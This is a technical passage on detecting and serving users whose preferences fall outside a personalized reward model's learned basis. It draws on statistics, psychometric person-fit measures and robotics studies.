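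The earlier user with the reward direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) can illustrate how a shortage of answers compares with a missing direction. This user likes brevity and cares most about cited sources, which the basis lacks. Suppose their reward vector has length 1, they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and response differences are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each direction. Their true reward then predicts 67% of their choices, about the accuracy of the better models on Community Alignment. The best reward in the span predicts 60%, with an average loss about 0.06 higher.

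Error in estimating the weights can easily add more loss than the missing direction does. With K signed weights, n answers and no penalty, the average loss on new comparisons is roughly K/(2n) above the best the basis can achieve. For eight basis functions, that is 0.1 with 40 answers and 0.02 with 200, so estimation error adds more loss than the missing direction until the user has answered about 65 questions. A good penalty lowers this number. A developer can also fit the weights to 10, 20, 40 and 80 of the user's answers and plot the held-out accuracy. If the curve is still rising, it is too early to conclude that the basis is the problem.

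### Comparing accuracy with other users

A natural next step is to compare the user's held-out accuracy with that of other people. They should be people whose choices were not used to learn the basis, because a basis usually fits the people it was learned from better than new users. They should also have given as many answers for fitting as the user did and judged similar pairs, since accuracy depends on both.

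If a model predicts a share p of n comparisons correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose typical accuracy is 80% and this user's is 70%. With 15 comparisons, the standard error is 12 percentage points, so the gap is less than one standard error. With 200 comparisons, it is 3.2 points, and the gap is about three standard errors. In the PRISM data that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median user had 15 held-out pairs and nobody had more than 32. If the model's true accuracy for a user is 80%, it will get 10 or fewer of 15 predictions right about one time in six.

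People also differ in how consistently they choose. If the true accuracies of well-served users have a standard deviation of 5 points, a gap of 10 points after 200 comparisons is only 1.7 standard deviations once sampling error is included. More comparisons from this user would reduce the sampling error but not the variation between people. So even a large, reliable gap shows only that the user is hard to predict.

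Recommender systems have the same problem with "grey sheep", users whose ratings neither agree nor disagree consistently with those of any group. A system that predicts a person's ratings from those of similar people has little useful data for these users. Researchers typically look for grey sheep by measuring how strongly a user's ratings correlate with other users' ratings or how far the user is from the nearest cluster.

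Neither measure shows whether a reward basis can describe the user. Suppose nearly all seen users like brevity and warmth equally, but a few differ enough for the basis to contain both functions. A new user who likes brevity and equally dislikes warmth agrees with the majority on half of all comparisons, as a grey sheep might, yet the signed weights (1, −1) describe this user exactly. Conversely, the user who wants brevity and sources may agree with many seen users most of the time and still lie outside the span.

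Checking the population as a whole doesn't help either. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) learns several reward functions from comparisons without annotator identities. The goal is that, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that prefer one response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. A set of functions can meet this standard even if none of them fits a particular person, because the 30% of annotators who prefer a response in one pair can be different people from the 30% in another pair.

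### Why a confident fit can still be wrong

PReF measures uncertainty about the weights with a matrix H, which depends on which pairs the user judged and on the fitted probabilities. H does not directly depend on whether the fitted weights explain the user's answers, so narrow uncertainty is not by itself evidence of a good fit.

Suppose a user cares only about sources and judges 200 pairs that vary independently in brevity, warmth and sources. The fitted weights on brevity and warmth will be close to zero. With λ = 1, each diagonal entry of H is about 200/4 + 1 = 51, which gives each weight a standard error of 0.14. These small errors correctly indicate that the user is indifferent to brevity and warmth, but the model still predicts every choice at about 50%. The user variance in Variational Reward Factorization also shrinks with every answer, although Lee and colleagues show a case where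 a user with mixed tastes has a larger variance than a more consistent user with the same number of answers.

Psychometricians have long studied whether a model fits an individual. Their person-fit statistics look for test-takers with aberrant patterns of answers, such as someone who solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones. In the Rasch model, a common model of test answers, the probability of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty), which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) describes l_z as one of the most popular of these statistics. It compares the log-probability of a person's answers with its expected value and divides the difference by its standard deviation. For a reward basis it simplifies to

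$$l_z=\frac{\sum_i(1-p_i)\,t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,t_i^2}},\qquad t_i=s_i^\top w$$

where t_i is the fitted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and p_i = σ(t_i) is the predicted probability of the user's choice. A confident wrong prediction has a large negative t_i, so it pushes l_z down. If the model and its weights are correct, l_z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

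However, l_z cannot detect a user outside the span when it is computed on the answers used for fitting. At the best signed weights without a penalty, the gradient Σ(1 − p_i)s_i is zero. The numerator of l_z is the dot product of this gradient with w, so l_z is also zero, however badly the basis describes the user. When the basis描述 the user's choices poorly, fitting shrinks the weights, which moves the predicted probabilities toward 50% and keeps them in line with the modest accuracy. This doesn't happen on a test where question difficulties are estimated from other people, because no single ability score can fit someone who fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones.

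A milder form of this problem occurs in psychometrics. According to *Simplicity Above Elegance*, Tom Snijders showed in 2001 that l_z and similar statistics no longer follow a standard normal distribution when ability is estimated from the same answers. New comparisons avoid the exact cancellation, but l_z will still tend to be near zero if the weights have shrunk by the right amount.

A poor person-fit score also does not reveal its cause. Psychometricians have used such statistics to look for exam fraud and careless survey answers. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a Rasch-model study, reports person fit but does not establish why some people fit poorly. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), the test-takers were language models answering medical questions. Strong models mostly had person-fit scores in the normal range of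 −1.96 to 1.96, while weak models had more widely scattered and often lower scores. Unusual answer patterns and low accuracy therefore occurred together, which makes it harder to tell an unusual test-taker from a poor one.

### Inferred consistency in robotics

Roboticists have tested a detector for people whose goals a robot cannot represent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot infer a person's weights θ together with a number β for how consistently the person acts on them. The robot assumes that a person demonstrates the movement x with probability

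$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(x)\big)$$

where Φ(x) lists the movement's features, such as its distance from a laptop, and θᵀΦ(x) is its cost. (Here β measures consistency and has nothing to do with the penalty for departing from the reference policy.) With β = 0 the person moves at random, and a very large β means they nearly always choose the cheapest movement. Doubling θ and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the length of θ at 1.

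The robot starts with equal probability on every combination of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and updates these probabilities after each demonstration. If the most likely β falls below a threshold for every weight vector, no available goal explains the person's demonstrations well, and the robot can flag the problem. The researchers suggest calibrating the threshold on a few simulated movements.

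In the experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the correct weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for all weights |
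| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high β on avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, correct weights from all 12 |

The last two cases show how the method can fail. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low because other paths did not avoid the laptop. The robot could represent the goal of keeping the cup close to the table, but people demonstrated it imperfectly. They lowered the cup gradually, whereas the robot's formula favored lowering it at once, so their demonstrations looked noisy.

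The researchers also let people correct a moving robot by pushing it. For speed, the robot estimated β from a single push u:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Someone who pushes the arm sideways to straighten the cup may accidentally lower the cup slightly. A much gentler downward push would have lowered it as far, so the estimated β for lowering the cup is small. In a study with another 12 participants, β was significantly higher for corrections to features the robot knew (p = 0.0017).

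In a third study, again with 12 people, the robot learned less from pushes with a low β. When people corrected a feature missing from its model, it ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior than a robot that treated every push as reliable. The two robots did about equally well when the model included the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the first robot, but did not rate it significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

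The length of the user's fitted reward vector is the reward basis's counterpart of β. The user who wants brevity and sources has a true reward vector of length 1, but the best fit in a basis of brevity and warmth has length 0.53. A user who likes only brevity, with a true length of 0.53, would produce the same fit. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their method, which cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose and can misclassify a missing goal as slight noise.

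Comparisons also carry less information than demonstrations. A demonstration is a choice among a vast number of possible movements, which the researchers approximated with 1,500 samples. Picking one of 1,500 options can convey more than ten bits, while a comparison conveys at most one. A language-model user would therefore have to make many more comparisons than a robot needs demonstrations.

The length of the weight vector can also mislead if the basis changes along with the weights. When Eldagla and colleagues reversed each recorded choice with probability one half and refitted their model, held-out accuracy fell to chance, but the length of the shared weight vector w̄ on Community Alignment fell only from 1.136 to 1.124. A developer should compare lengths only when the basis is frozen, and should measure the length of V w rather than of w.

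A flexible model makes this kind of detection harder. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) avoids a fixed list of features by training a neural network on the person's input. Such a network can learn goals that the designer did not foresee, but it can also fit almost any small set of inputs. Bobu and colleagues expect that with more expressive models, it will take many diverse inputs to show that no explanation fits them all.

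### Patterns in the errors

Accuracy and β summarize how many errors a model makes, but the pattern of those errors can distinguish a missing direction from noise. When the user who wants sources picks the answer the model didn't predict, that answer usually cites more sources than the other one. The errors for a careless user show no such pattern.

A score test measures this pattern for a candidate direction q in the embedding, perpendicular to every column of V. For each comparison, the developer computes qᵀΔ_i, how much more of the candidate quality the chosen response has. Some of this difference may be predictable from the basis scores, for example because brief answers tend to cite fewer sources. The developer therefore removes the predictable part:

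$$d_i=q^\top\Delta_i-c^\top s_i,\qquad c=\Big(\sum_i v_i\,s_is_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i v_i\,s_i\,(q^\top\Delta_i),\qquad v_i=p_i(1-p_i)$$

The test statistic has the same form as l_z, with d_i in place of t_i:

$$T=\frac{\sum_i(1-p_i)\,d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i^2}}$$

If the user's reward lies in the span, T is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A large positive T means the user likes the candidate quality more than the basis can express, and a large negative T means they dislike it. Subtracting cᵀs_i corrects for having fitted the weights to the same answers, as Snijders's correction does for l_z. The formula assumes signed weights and more answers than basis functions. If the weights are confined to the hull, T could also be large because the constraint forced them to the wrong values.

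A developer who tries many directions will find a large T by chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of directions. For an overall rate of 5%, |T| must exceed 1.96 with one direction, 3.02 with 20, and 4.37 with 4,096. When directions overlap, simulation gives a less strict threshold. The developer uses the fitted model to simulate answers to the same pairs, refits the weights, and records the largest |T| across the directions. The developer repeats this a thousand times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

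The table shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting the user who wants brevity and sources, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, if the user's noise is known to be typical | 330 |
| Score test, sources as the only candidate | 65 |
| Score test, sources among 20 candidates | 125 |
| Score test, sources among 4,096 candidates | 230 |

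The score test needs fewer comparisons because it checks for a specific pattern, and the developer doesn't need to know how noisy the user's choices are. But these figures assume that one of the candidates points exactly along the missing direction. If the taste is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular candidates, each has a tenth of its strength, and detecting any one of them takes 100 times as many comparisons. Correlated qualities increase the number less. If sources have a correlation of −0.75 with brevity, the test needs about 2.3 times as many.

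The developer must also choose the candidates without looking at the answers used for the test. With 200 answers and 4,096 coordinates, some direction almost always fits all of the user's choices, including the careless ones. Candidates can come from named concepts, although their directions can depend on which model wrote the example texts. They can also come from the errors in predicting other users' answers. Studies based on the Rasch model, such as *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, routinely apply principal component analysis to the differences between predicted and actual answers to check whether the test measures more than one ability. A developer could similarly average (1 − p_i)Δ_i for each user, remove the part inside the span, and find the directions along which these averages vary most from user to user.

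If the test finds nothing, the developer should check whether it could have detected a preference. They can simulate choices on the user's actual pairs, with a preference for sources added at a plausible strength, and count how often the test detects it. Eldagla and colleagues ran a related check on the population direction. They injected a preference for fluency into both datasets, and refitting recovered it with cosines of 0.98 on PRISM and 0.996 on Community Alignment. But that fit pooled everyone's choices, so it does not show how well a preference can be detected from a single user's answers.

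### Questions that the basis scores as ties

Most ordinary pairs are inefficient for this purpose because they differ in many ways at once. A developer can instead ask about pairs that score the same on every basis function, so that VᵀΔ = 0, but differ along one candidate direction. For example, the two answers could be equally brief and warm, with only one citing sources. Every user in the span is indifferent between them, whatever their weights, so the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either answer. PReF would never select such a pair, because its measure of uncertainty is zero when all the basis scores tie.

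Under the in-span model, the probability that a user picks the answer with sources either all ten times or never is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. If the developer tests 20 candidate directions with ten questions each, which takes 200 questions, the probability that at least one gives ten identical answers is about 0.04. The developer can ask fewer questions by running the score test on the answers the user has already given, picking the most promising candidate, and asking ten new questions about that one. The figure of 0.002 then needs no correction, because the new answers played no part in the selection.

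Requiring ten identical answers misses many people whose choices are somewhat noisy. Someone who picks the answer with sources 80% of the time gives ten identical answers only 11% of the time. With 30 questions about one candidate, the developer can instead flag anyone who gives the same answer at least 24 times. This flags an indifferent user 0.14% of the time and the 80% user 61% of the time. Using pairs that differ more also helps. When two answers differ only in sources, the user in the running example picks the one with more sources 69% of the time if the difference is one standard deviation, and 83% if it is two.

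Pairs with exactly tied scores are hard to write, but small imbalances matter little. If the model predicts 55% instead of 50% for the answer with sources in every pair, the probability of ten identical choices rises from 0.002 to 0.003. The developer can generate many answers, embed them, and keep the pairs whose basis scores are closest. The developer should also vary the prompts and randomize which answer appears on the left, so that a user who always clicks on the left doesn't seem to have a strong preference.

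Even a clear result doesn't prove that the user cares about sources. Answers with sources may also contain more links or sound more academic, and the user may be reacting to that. The result also doesn't show that the user is unusual. If most other people give the same answers, the basis lacks a preference that nearly everyone shares, and the developer should add it to the population direction.

Robotics again has a close precedent. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a person's demonstrations and sort a given list of features into those the person taught well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, sets the weights of irrelevant ones near zero, and treats the neglected ones as unknown. It then asks about the pair of movements that should reduce its uncertainty most, which tends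 to be a pair that differs in the neglected features, and tells the person which features to focus on.

In simulations, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard question selection when there were few questions. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly. The method resolves uncertainty about features already on the list, so it cannot discover a missing one. Explanations can also mislead when the goal is detection, because someone told to look at the sources will probably form an opinion about them, even if they would never have noticed them in ordinary use.

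### Repeated questions and tastes the embedding lacks

Asking the same question twice measures noise directly, without any reward model. If a user picks the response they like less with probability ε, their two answers agree with probability R = (1 − ε)² + ε². Solving for the accuracy of a perfect model gives

$$1-\varepsilon=\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

Repeating questions can distinguish the two earlier users, for each of whom the model is right 62% of the time. The first is partly outside the span and makes random errors on 20% of questions, while the second is inside the span and makes them on 38%. The first gives the same answer twice on 68% of repeated questions and the second on 53%. About 80 repeated pairs are enough to tell these rates apart with 80% power. The first user's 68% agreement rate implies that a perfect model would be right 80% of the time, so the 18-point gap between that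 and the actual 62% must come from the model.

The formula assumes equal noise on every pair, but people are less consistent when they like both answers about equally. The formula then overstates what a perfect model could achieve. Users may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are, so the developer should leave some time before repeating a question and swap the positions of the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring annotators' inconsistency to check whether recorded preferences are valid, and finds that this inconsistency varies between domains. The repeated questions should therefore probably cover the same subjects as the accuracy test.

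Repeated questions matter most for a taste that the embedding doesn't contain, such as the earlier user's dislike of repeated advice. Suppose that whether the user has heard the advice before is unrelated to everything the embedding records. Then the prediction errors don't correlate with any embedding direction. The score test finds nothing, the fitted weights shrink, and the user looks careless. The developer also can't search the embedding for tie questions about this taste, because the taste has no direction there.

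Asking the same question twice can still reveal that something is missing. If the user has already heard the advice both times the question appears, they will reject it both times, so their answers will be consistent even though the predictions are poor. But if they first hear the advice between the two questions, their answers will differ for a good reason, and the change will look like noise even in this test. The developer may have to ask the user what they are reacting to.

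### Screening many users

A test that works well for one person can produce mostly false alarms when a developer applies it to everyone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have a taste outside the span, and a score test with 20 candidates detects 80% of these users with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test flags 80 of them and 495 other users, so only 14% of the flagged users lie outside the span.

Asking each flagged user 30 tie questions about their candidate direction would remove nearly all the false alarms. If the test picked the right candidate for the 80 correctly flagged users, and they choose according to their taste 80% of the time, about 49 of them would pass the threshold of 24 identical answers. On average, fewer than one of the other 495 would pass. This takes about 17,000 questions, compared with 300,000 to ask every user about even one candidate. The procedure still misses about half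 of the 100 users outside the span, and it can only find people who have already answered enough ordinary questions for the score test to work.

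## Serving a user the basis does not fit

The table lists ways a developer can respond after finding that the basis does not fit a user, ordered from the fewest resources required to the most.

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fall back on the population direction | The user's answers are too few or too noisy | An unusual user gets the majority's preferences |
| Add a direction to the basis | The taste is linear in the embedding but outside the span | The new direction captures something other than the taste |
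| Infer preferences from examples in the prompt | The taste varies with the question or is not linear in the embedding | The model treats the user like the people in its training data |

### Falling back on the majority

The population direction is hard to beat for most people, and *P-GenRM* reports another example. On a version of PRISM filtered to keep users who seemed easy to personalize for, a single 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 58.3% for VPL and 56.7% for PAL. The single model may have had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the unfiltered data.

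The simplest fallback rule is to compare the user's fitted weights with the population direction on held-out answers and keep whichever predicts more of them. Suppose the population direction rewards only warmth. For the user who wants brevity and sources, the best reward in the span predicts 60% of choices and the population direction predicts 50%. With 40 held-out answers, the rule keeps the better predictor only about four times in five. A penalty that pulls the weights towards the average avoids this all-or-nothing choice.

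Falling back on the population direction can also harm a user. Suppose a user likes long answers, and their own reward would predict 67% of their choices. A population direction that rewards brevity could predict only 33%, and steering with it would give this user worse answers than the reference policy does. A more cautious fallback multiplies the population direction by a number between 0 and 1, fitted to the user's answers. This user would get a multiplier near 0, which leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. But the multiplier also weakens preferences the user shares with the population, such as factual accuracy, so the developer should keep those in a separate reward function with a fixed weight.

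### Letting the user teach a new direction

Adding a direction takes few answers from the user if the developer already knows which one to add. By the earlier estimates, fitting one new weight to n answers adds 1/(2n) to this user's loss and leaving out sources adds 0.06, so adding the weight lowers the loss after about nine answers. If the developer has to estimate all 4,096 coordinates of the direction from this user's choices without a regularization penalty, it takes about 34,000 answers.

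This is the reason to have people teach the missing feature directly, as in the feature-learning method of Bobu and colleagues, where a person guides a robot arm away from a laptop. They considered asking people to rate positions with numbers, but the robot would need a great many ratings, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences. The method therefore uses only the order of the positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along the path, and assumes that the feature φ never increases:

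$$\phi(s_i)\ge\phi(s_j)\quad\text{whenever } i<j$$

The 190 ordered pairs from a path of 20 positions overlap heavily, so together they carry only about 61 bits of information, though this is still far more than a single comparison provides. The method works best when the paths start at different heights and lead away in different directions. People can easily provide such paths for distance from an object, but it may be harder for a feature such as slowing down near objects.

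On a real arm with seven joints, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran their user study online in a simulator. This made people's input less precise, but participants still found the procedure intuitive. The researchers also compared the method with training a neural network on the whole reward at once. When the robot knew some features and had to learn a missing one, the method's reward generalized better to new situations. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method usually did better, but its advantage was less clear with features novices taught in the simulator.

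A user could rank five answers by how well they cite sources, which gives ten ordered pairs but only about 7 bits of information. If the user can name the quality, the developer can have a language model write answers with and without sources, then average the differences between their embeddings to estimate a direction for that quality. Even a rough estimate helps. Suppose it has a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction and the rest of it is unrelated to anything the user cares about. If the user always picks the higher-reward answer and the differences between answers are spread evenly in all directions, agreement with the user's choices rises from 70% to 81%.

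### Asking about the new direction

After the developer adds a direction, the user's weight on it is unknown, while earlier answers have given some information about the other weights. Merker and colleagues handle a similar situation in robotics by adjusting how firmly the robot holds each of its estimates. For a reward basis, a simple version gives each weight its own penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)+\frac12\sum_k\lambda_k\,(w_k-m_k)^2$$

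Here m_k is the earlier estimate of weight k. A large λ_k keeps a weight near that estimate, and λ_k = 0 lets new answers determine the new weight. Merker and colleagues also cap the length of the whole weight vector at 1, which stops the new weight from growing without bound.

In simulations, a robot arm carried a utensil or a cup of coffee, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of four relevant features. Across 20 such cases, the adjusted estimates gave an average reward 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Much of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates for the neglected features.

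The old weights in a reward basis can mislead, for example when brief answers tend to cite fewer sources. The developer should therefore refit them with the new direction included.

Telling people what to look at helped at first, but in simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward later got worse, because people who attend only to that feature give no information about how to balance it against the others. In the study with 12 participants, explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, but participants did not significantly prefer them. Some wanted to weigh all the features themselves. A developer could explain the first few questions and then let users judge the answers as a whole, although Merker and colleagues have not tested when to stop explaining.

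### When a direction should join the shared basis

If many users share a taste, the developer can pool their comparisons to estimate its direction. The median user in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and at that rate about 500 people with the same taste would supply the 34,000 comparisons needed. If 1% of users have the taste, the developer needs about 50,000 users to find those 500. If the direction were restricted to 100 unknown numbers instead of 4,096, about 13 people with the taste would be enough. These rough break-even points assume that the developer already knows which users share the taste.

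A new direction also adds a weight to estimate for every user. With 40 answers per user and no penalty, the extra weight raises everyone's loss by about 0.0125. If the direction lowers the loss by 0.06 for users who need it, the average loss falls only if at least 21% of users need it. With 200 answers per user, the threshold is about 4%.

The developer can avoid most of this drawback by keeping the direction's weight at zero unless a user's answers show that they need it. The developer then needs enough people with a rare taste to estimate its direction, but they don't have to be a large share of the population. For a rare taste, generating several answers and picking the one with the highest reward makes more sense than merging parameters, which would require another specialist model.

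The closest experiment is in *P-GenRM*, which compared 0, 25, 50, 100 and 125 prototype users. Accuracy rose with up to 50 prototypes and was slightly lower at 100, which the researchers attribute to dividing users too finely. The experiment averaged accuracy over all users, so it does not show whether the smallest groups would have gained from more prototypes.

### Inferring a reward from examples in the prompt

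Few-shot preference optimization, which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, introduced, does without a reward basis. The developer puts a few of the user's past choices in the prompt and trains the language model to favor the response that the same user chose for a different question. With x standing for the question together with those past choices, and y₁ for the chosen response, training minimizes

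$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The difference between the first two terms is the implicit reward difference divided by β, and the loss pushes it towards a fixed target. The method does not need to fit weights for a new user, because the past choices in the prompt change the model's output directly. In an extended version, the model writes a description of the user and then answers with that description in its context.

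Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic choices. For general questions, they used 1,500 invented users and tested on new users and new questions. GPT-4o preferred the personalized answers to the starting model's 82.6% of the time, and 90.3% of the time with the written description. It preferred VPL's answers 67.3% of the time.

Fifty real people each compared nine pairs of answers and then judged personalized answers to 11 new questions. The personalized answers won 68.2% of comparisons with the starting model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same data. This is encouraging for a method trained entirely on synthetic users. But in the synthetic test, a model trained on everyone's preferences, with no information about the user, beat the starting model 72.4% of the time. The human study did not include that model,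 so some of the gain may not come from matching individual taste.

Singh and colleagues report that their method predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on the whole population. The 82.8% figure is well above even LoRe's disputed 71%, so it needs an independent check.

The method still depends on its training users. Singh and colleagues wanted users to overlap enough for the model to transfer what it learned from one to another, so they regenerated data when users disagreed too much. They also left out preferences about values to avoid amplifying harmful biases. Both choices are reasonable, but they exclude some of the people a fixed basis is least likely to fit. The model did worse even on new combinations of familiar preferences. For reviews of films and books, the version with written descriptions won 92.3% of comparisons for users who cared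 about either tone or length, and 84.6% for users who cared about both.

A few answers also carry little information. Nine two-way choices can distinguish at most 512 kinds of user. Suppose one training user in 10,000 has a certain taste and picks the matching answer 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it half the time. For a user with this taste, a model that weighs the evidence correctly needs about 48 answers on average to raise the taste's probability to one half. If no training user had the taste, nothing in the training data supports giving it any probability.

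### A reward model that writes its own criteria

*P-GenRM* uses a language model as the reward model. The model takes the question and some of the user's past choices, writes a description of the user, lists weighted criteria for that question, and scores each response against them. It can therefore favor brevity while the user is driving and expressiveness in casual conversation, which fixed weights on a linear basis often cannot do.

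The method averages several such evaluations to reduce noise. It also finds the prototype nearest to the user, picks similar users from that prototype's group, and adds the average of evaluations based on their preferences. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted by the 8-billion-parameter version on PRISM and on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

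| Evaluations used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None (single Bradley–Terry reward model) | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| 1 for the user | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| 16 for the user | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 32 for the user | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 for the user, 8 for similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 for the user, 16 for similar users | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| 8 for similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

Adding data from a few similar users helps a little, but 32 evaluations from the user alone work almost as well. On PRISM, similar users' preferences alone predict a user's preferences worse than a single reward for everyone does. Assigning a person to the nearest group is therefore a poor substitute for that person's own answers, and an unusual person may not have much in common with even the nearest group.

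*P-GenRM* tested its method on new users with little history. Six language models answered questions, and three others, rather than real users, ranked the answers according to each user's needs. The method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with these, compared with 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. Each correlation reported for the three subject areas could come from comparing a single pair of rankings of six items. If they all do, the whole 0.019 advantage amounts to the smallest possible difference in correlation in one subject area.

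The researchers also checked whether accuracy was lower for small groups. Accuracy across the PRISM groups ranged from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The median group had 105 samples, and chance would produce a spread of about that size, so they found no sign of unequal treatment. But the groups are based on the model's descriptions of users. If the model describes someone's taste wrongly, that person ends up in the wrong group, and the group's average hides the error.

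### Which preferences to serve

A misfit test does not measure whether a system should serve a user's preference. One user may want forms of address that matter in their culture, and another may want answers that encourage violence. If both choose consistently and the basis captures neither preference, the test will show similar errors for both. Harmful preferences can also lie within the span of the basis, such as one that puts a negative weight on harmlessness.

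In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that setting the limits of personalization is a normative decision. They propose three tiers. The law rules out some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organization sets its own limits, so one company may allow models with far-left or far-right values while another allows only centrist models. Users are free to personalize whatever remains, such as style and reading level. An earlier version of the framework, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), also lets organizations require certain behavior from personalized models, such as presenting several viewpoints on contentious topics.

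No tier may override the ones above it. Weights alone cannot enforce this rule, because a large enough weight on one reward function outweighs any fixed penalty on another, so the developer has to block prohibited answers separately. Before adding a direction, the developer should read the answers that score highest and lowest on it to check what it rewards.

Without a new direction, a user whom the basis fits badly is left with the majority's preferences, but adding one requires that user to answer extra questions. Kirk and colleagues warn that minoritized communities may need more personalization than others and so bear more of this work.
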